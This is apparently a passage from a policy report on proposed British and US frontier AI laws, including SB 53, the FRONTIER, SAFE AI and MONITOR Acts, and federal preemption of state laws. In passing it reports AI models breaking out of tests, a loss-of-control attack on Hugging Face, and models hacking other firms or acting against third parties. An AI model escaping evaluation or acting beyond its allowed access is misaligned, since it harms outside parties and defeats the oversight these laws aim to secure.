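Britain has a testing institute that no American state could match, but it has no law on frontier AI. Labour promised in July 2024 to pass a law covering developers of the most powerful models, but has not introduced a bill. In November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI, and Britain will pursue such an agreement as president of the G20 in 2027. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles before a domestic bill, although a parliamentary committee had asked for a bill in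 September.

There is a reasonable case for this order, because most frontier developers are foreign and a British law might lead some of them to release fewer models in Britain or share less with the institute. But international principles would also be soft law, and British legislators have already seen in the dispute over Google's Seoul commitments how little they can do if they think a company has broken its word.

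### Whether the laws added anything

A law that enforces a company's own promises may lead the company to promise less. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate document for complying with SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. It could then drop an important promise from the voluntary policy two months later without necessarily changing the text that the state can enforce. In July 2026, KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had warned that many frontier developers were quietly walking back safety commitments. Competition explains much of that retreat, which began before SB 53, but the law did not stop it.

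On the content of safety frameworks, California mostly wrote existing voluntary practice into law and left companies free to weaken it. A framework with weak thresholds is as lawful as a strict one. In Europe, the Commission can decide that a developer's measures are inadequate even if the developer has followed them exactly. That power matters more than the size of the fines because it lets an official disagree with the company about what is safe.

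California's real additions are the duties that produce information, and the Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in the most important of them. The legislature could close the gap by restoring wording that it removed in 2025, when no frontier developer had yet reported an attack like this one.

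## Proposals in Congress on frontier AI

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026, and the similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed over the next two months, raised the same question for Congress as for California. No agency had general power over frontier models, but Congress had draft legislation, as it did for electricity in 2003.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June. In July they introduced a shorter revision, the FRONTIER Act, in the same week as the OpenAI breakout. Trahan's office called the breakout "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in a release. The bill grew out of the June draft and was not a response to the breakout, but the breakout gave the sponsors a much better argument for it.

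### What Congress did between July and December

By mid-September there was a "panic" about AI, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. A day later, Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Trahan's office.

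The main Senate effort was a negotiation between Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Rozen (2026) reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that companies would have to show they were taking reasonable precautions against harm. The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A duty to take reasonable precautions doesn't go out of date as models change, but courts would have had to decide what it meant, as with Ohio's safe harbour.

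Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, considered this bill the most likely vehicle for action in 2026 but reported that negotiators disagreed on how far to go. The talks had stopped by September 29. Cruz said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that any markup, the committee session to amend and vote on a bill, would have to wait for the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

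That day, senators also blocked a bill that would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days of access to models, and six companies signed the White House accord. The talks had already stalled when Everett and Gold published their story before dawn, so the accord does not seem to have displaced the legislation, though it may have made it easier to leave the talks stalled.

By early December Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. It did have stronger bills than it had in September.

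### The Great American AI Act

The June draft ran to nearly 300 pages and also covered education, jobs and fraud. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the provisions on frontier models were the important ones for AI developers. Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out those provisions in *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow a safety framework, as SB 53 already does. They would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by CAISI, to check whether they followed the framework and whether it was good enough. California had dropped compulsory audits from SB 53 to win support for it. The draft would also protect whistleblowers, including contractors, and set fines of up to $1 million a day.

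The draft would have made the verifiers immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited. Without the threat of such claims, a verifier's main reason to be thorough would be the risk of losing its licence. That risk would have to be serious, because the developer chooses and pays its verifier.

CAISI would have gained the most. The draft would have given it a basis in statute, let it pay experts above the normal federal scale and authorised $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, about ten times its current budget. Congress would have had to provide the money each year, and it has often authorised sums that it never provided. The draft therefore let CAISI charge fees to verifiers and large developers, which could be a steadier source of money.

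At least eight provisions called for studies or reports. GAO would have examined regulations that impede AI, liquid cooling for data centres and the security of model weights, while the Labor Department would have studied help for workers who lose their jobs to AI. None required anyone to decide on a rule afterwards. The study of model-weight security could still have been valuable, because outsiders know little about how well companies protect the weights.

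In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI model development. States could still have enforced general laws and laws on how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

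### The FRONTIER Act

The July bill dropped the chapters on education and jobs and sorted developers into three tiers. According to *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, each tier has the duties of the one below it as well as its own:

- A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.
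- A large developer also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. It must publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for an independent audit every year.
- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It must hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment.

The spending test covers laboratories that have raised billions but sell relatively little, which California's revenue threshold can miss.

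The definition of a critical safety incident is also broader than California's. The summary lists loss of control as an incident without requiring death or injury, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, so a company that broke its own framework for 30 days could owe $30 million. California caps fines at $1 million per violation.

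A new official in the Commerce Department, the under secretary for AI security, would have had 180 days to write three rules. These would have set minimum requirements for frameworks, a licensing system for verifiers, and criteria for when a change to a model or framework counts as significant. The summary includes no penalty or default for missing the deadline. CISA has overrun a much longer deadline for its incident-reporting rule, and EPA missed its six-month deadlines for newly listed hazardous wastes. Until the under secretary wrote the licensing rule, no verifier could have had a licence, so the top tier could not have fulfilled its main duty.

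#### Emergency orders

If a verifier found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then issue a provisional order suspending the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too immediate. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new one. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Anyone who violated an order could be fined up to $10 million a day.

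This would be a real power, and much better defined than the export-control order Commerce used against Anthropic in June. But the procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could presumably still use export controls for other reasons, but a company fighting such an order would cite the clause that makes the procedure exclusive, as water utilities cited the 2018 water law against EPA.

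The standard for verifiers may be a bigger weakness. Verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The benefits of a popular product are large and easy to list, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. Even METR, with access to unpublished material, could not answer the verifiers' question for Anthropic's models. Any standard requires judgement, but a developer could easily dispute a verifier's judgement under this one.

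Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The lack of a reporting channel is odd, because the June draft had included whistleblower protection.

### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On October 16 Politico published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been sending to legislators. The Next Web reported that evaluators would not need a licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

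Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim argued that the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release, and that passing it could forestall stronger regulation. The chemical industry's lobbying for a security law after September 11 followed a similar pattern.

A more sympathetic explanation for the court requirement is that Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved after the export-control order in June. But getting a court's approval before acting is slow, and the danger in question is by definition imminent. The FRONTIER Act allows the order first and the hearing afterwards, which protects developers with much less delay.

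### The bills of November and December

On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs argues in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, that companies should not write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other firms. A discussion draft followed within two weeks. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service, and Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act.

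Hashim and colleagues compare the three proposals. All would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which is a large change from June.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards. Developers would be liable for harm when their models took unintended actions against third parties, so Hugging Face could probably have claimed its costs from OpenAI. Liability works even when an agency does nothing, though lawsuits take years.

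The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve or the resources that go into developing them, and require human oversight of the work. No earlier proposal contained this power. In practice, CAISI could prohibit a company from handing AI research over entirely to AI.

Most of these measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would take effect in the summer of 2028, about six months before President Trump's term ends. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but would depend on voluntary testing until then to learn which models needed an order. Placing evaluators inside several companies would also take far more people than CAISI has.

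The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and relies on independent verifiers for the testing. Hashim and colleagues see the bill as formalising what the Trump administration already does informally. The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on verifiers and contains no binding federal safety standards.

### Proposals for more study

Some members still want to gather information first. According to the office of Rep. George Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. A Senate bill on reporting and voluntary guidance at the Pentagon more closely resembles section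 1535, the order for a steering committee.

Monitoring could be useful groundwork for the SAFE AI Act. CAISI could not sensibly limit the rate of improvement without a way to measure it, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that there are no agreed metrics yet for self-improvement and loss of control. A law ordering CAISI to develop them now would let it set limits sooner if Congress later gave it that power.

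Zoë Baird, the former head of the Markle Foundation, wants a congressional commission on AI risk to report within six months. That would be faster than the 9/11 Commission, which took 20 months, and the National Security Commission on AI, which took more than two and a half years.

Unlike the AI commission of 2018, a new one could displace serious bills, because opponents could ask their colleagues to wait for its findings. But none of the bills seems likely to become law in the next few weeks, so a commission that Congress set up in December would delay little. It would report in mid-2027, when the new Congress might be ready to use its advice. A commission created next summer would be harder to defend, especially if a committee had already approved a bill.

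### How the proposals compare

The earlier cases suggest six questions to ask of each proposal, and the most revealing is usually what happens if the agency does nothing.

| Proposal | Whom it binds | What forces a decision | What applies meanwhile | Who pays | Access | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Mainly developers with revenue above $500 million | States regain their powers after three years | Duties in the statute | Up to $100 million a year from Congress, plus fees | Verifiers see company materials | Displaces laws on developing models |
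| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developers in three tiers | 180-day deadlines for three rules | Duties in the statute, but no licensed verifiers | Developers hire auditors and verifiers | Verifiers see unredacted records at any time | Bars new duties in three areas |
| SAFE AI Act, December draft | Frontier developers | Most measures start after 18 months | Emergency orders and state law | Probably the government, for its own evaluators | Government evaluators work inside companies | Leaves stronger laws in place |
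| MONITOR Act, December | Developers of advanced models | No release without approval | State law | Probably developers, for verifiers | Verifiers test models | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| Commission on AI risk | Nobody | A six-month deadline to report | State law and voluntary review | Taxpayers | Depends on the statute | No effect |

Among these proposals, the MONITOR Act's default is most like that of the 1984 landfill ban. If the regulator is slow, the developer can't release its model, so companies would want the regulator to have enough staff and clear rules. The risk is that developers would press the regulator to approve models too quickly, as with drug-approval deadlines. A developer with a rival about to launch would push at least as hard as a drug company.

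Under the July FRONTIER Act, by contrast, companies could have released models under frameworks not subject to any federal minimum if the under secretary had acted slowly. Developers that wanted weak rules would have had little reason to speed up the process.

### Should federal law displace state law?

The dispute over federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, has probably reduced support for these bills more than any disagreement about safety.

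#### The case for one standard

Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that California, New York and Illinois had done serious work but that AI risks cross state lines. They also thought a law written by both parties would outlast changes of government. A company usually trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest large state can set the rule for everyone, including people who have no vote there. Representative Scott Peters, quoted by Obernolte's office, warned of a "fifty-state patchwork".

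OpenAI prefers the term "reverse federalism" for a process in which states adopt similar laws that later become a national standard. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* presents the California, New York and Illinois laws as a common baseline. The three laws are alike, so a company can comply with all of them at little extra cost. This weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, at least for frontier safety.

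A better argument for preemption is that the federal rules might be stronger. The July FRONTIER Act included outside verifiers, minimum requirements for frameworks, daily fines and emergency orders. SB 53 has none of these. Someone who cared only about how strictly the law treats frontier developers could reasonably have traded SB 53 for it. Preemption is also what many companies want most from Congress, so offering it may be the only way to get their support for duties they would otherwise fight.

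#### The case against

A federal law can remove state rules on the day it passes, but the rules that replace them may take years. Until then, neither level of government would have full rules in force. The Institute for Security and Technology calls this gap the main risk in the June draft, which relied on evaluation methods and licensed assessors that do not exist. CISA's unfinished reporting rule shows how long the gap could last.

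Preemption would also stop states from strengthening their laws in response to incidents. The July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on incident reporting, auditing and catastrophic-risk transparency, so California could not have closed the gap in SB 53 that the Hugging Face attack exposed. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets of the preemption clause. But the clause forbids only "new" obligations, and the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, also describes it as taking precedence over new state laws. Courts would probably have had to decide whether the existing laws survived.

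Preemption can be broader than it first appears. The June draft covered any state law aimed at AI development, and Trahan's office acknowledged that this included a California law on disclosing summaries of training data. The draft included no federal equivalent, so the public would have lost that information.

*Congress Should Do Something* (2026), by Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. But Bullock thought its preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good as written. This criticism is hard to dismiss because Bullock wanted the rest of the bill to pass.

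A weak federal law could take the place of stronger rules. It would remove the state laws and give legislators a reason to say they had dealt with AI. Companies that wanted a single standard would have it, and would have little reason to support anything further. A modest statute might also reduce support for strict regulation, as voluntary programmes did in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. The commerce secretary would control most of the details, under a president who opposed regulation as recently as September. If the secretary set undemanding minimums, the states could no longer add stricter rules.

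#### Ways to limit the damage

The June draft would end preemption after three years, so companies would have to return to Congress if they wanted it to continue. A temporary ban can become permanent, though. In 1998 Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, then kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016. Even if preemption ended on schedule, a state office that had closed for those three years would have lost its staff.

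Congress could instead delay preemption until the federal rules were in force. Companies that wanted one standard would need the under secretary to finish the rules on time, much as chemical manufacturers needed EPA to set treatment standards before the landfill ban took effect. This would close the gap in coverage, and it might be the only kind of preemption that speeds up the federal rules. However, states still could never go further than the federal rules once those took effect.

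The SAFE AI Act would set a federal minimum that states could exceed, which Jacobs calls "a floor – not a ceiling". The federal health privacy rule also leaves stricter state laws in force. Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards, so support for state power does not follow party lines. Leaving state laws in place avoids the objection that helped stall the 2022 privacy bill. But the bill may lose industry support, because companies wanted a federal law mainly to get a single standard.

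For frontier AI, a federal minimum looks like the safer choice for now. State frontier laws are few and similar and place fairly light burdens on developers, while the federal rules exist only as drafts. The case for a federal minimum would weaken if states began passing conflicting laws, or if a federal regulator showed that it could write and enforce its own rules.

### After the midterm elections

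Democrats will take control of Congress in January, as Hashim and colleagues note. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, and Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, is in line to take it.

In October Cantwell published six principles for AI legislation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents them as a basis for laws and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms, and Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) emphasises the proposed role of federal testing. The principles are not binding, but Cantwell is a likely committee chair, so they could determine which bill gets a hearing.

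The election also weakened the members who wanted to override state laws in return for light federal duties, so a bill like the June draft is now much less likely to pass the House. A strong bill could still fail, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the president can veto them. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Republican support therefore matters as much as it did in September, and of the three December bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte about the revised FRONTIER Act.

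Some Republicans may be willing to act. Representative Nathaniel Moran argued in Transformer, where Hashim writes, that the party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country advance quickly. A Transformer poll found that voters wanted the next president to support slowing AI down. Trahan told Democrats not to wait for the 2028 election.

The White House's position is harder to predict. It already presses developers to hire auditors and has used export controls against one developer, so putting some of this into law would be a smaller concession for Trump than accepting a regulator where there had been no oversight. But a president who prefers agreements he can change at will may see no reason to let Congress write them into law.

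The provisions in these bills most likely to pass soon impose no requirements on companies. Examples include a permanent CAISI with a larger authorised budget, a commission, or an order to measure AI self-improvement. Members can attach these to a defence or spending bill. A licensing system would need its own vote, or a president willing to sign a defence bill that included it.
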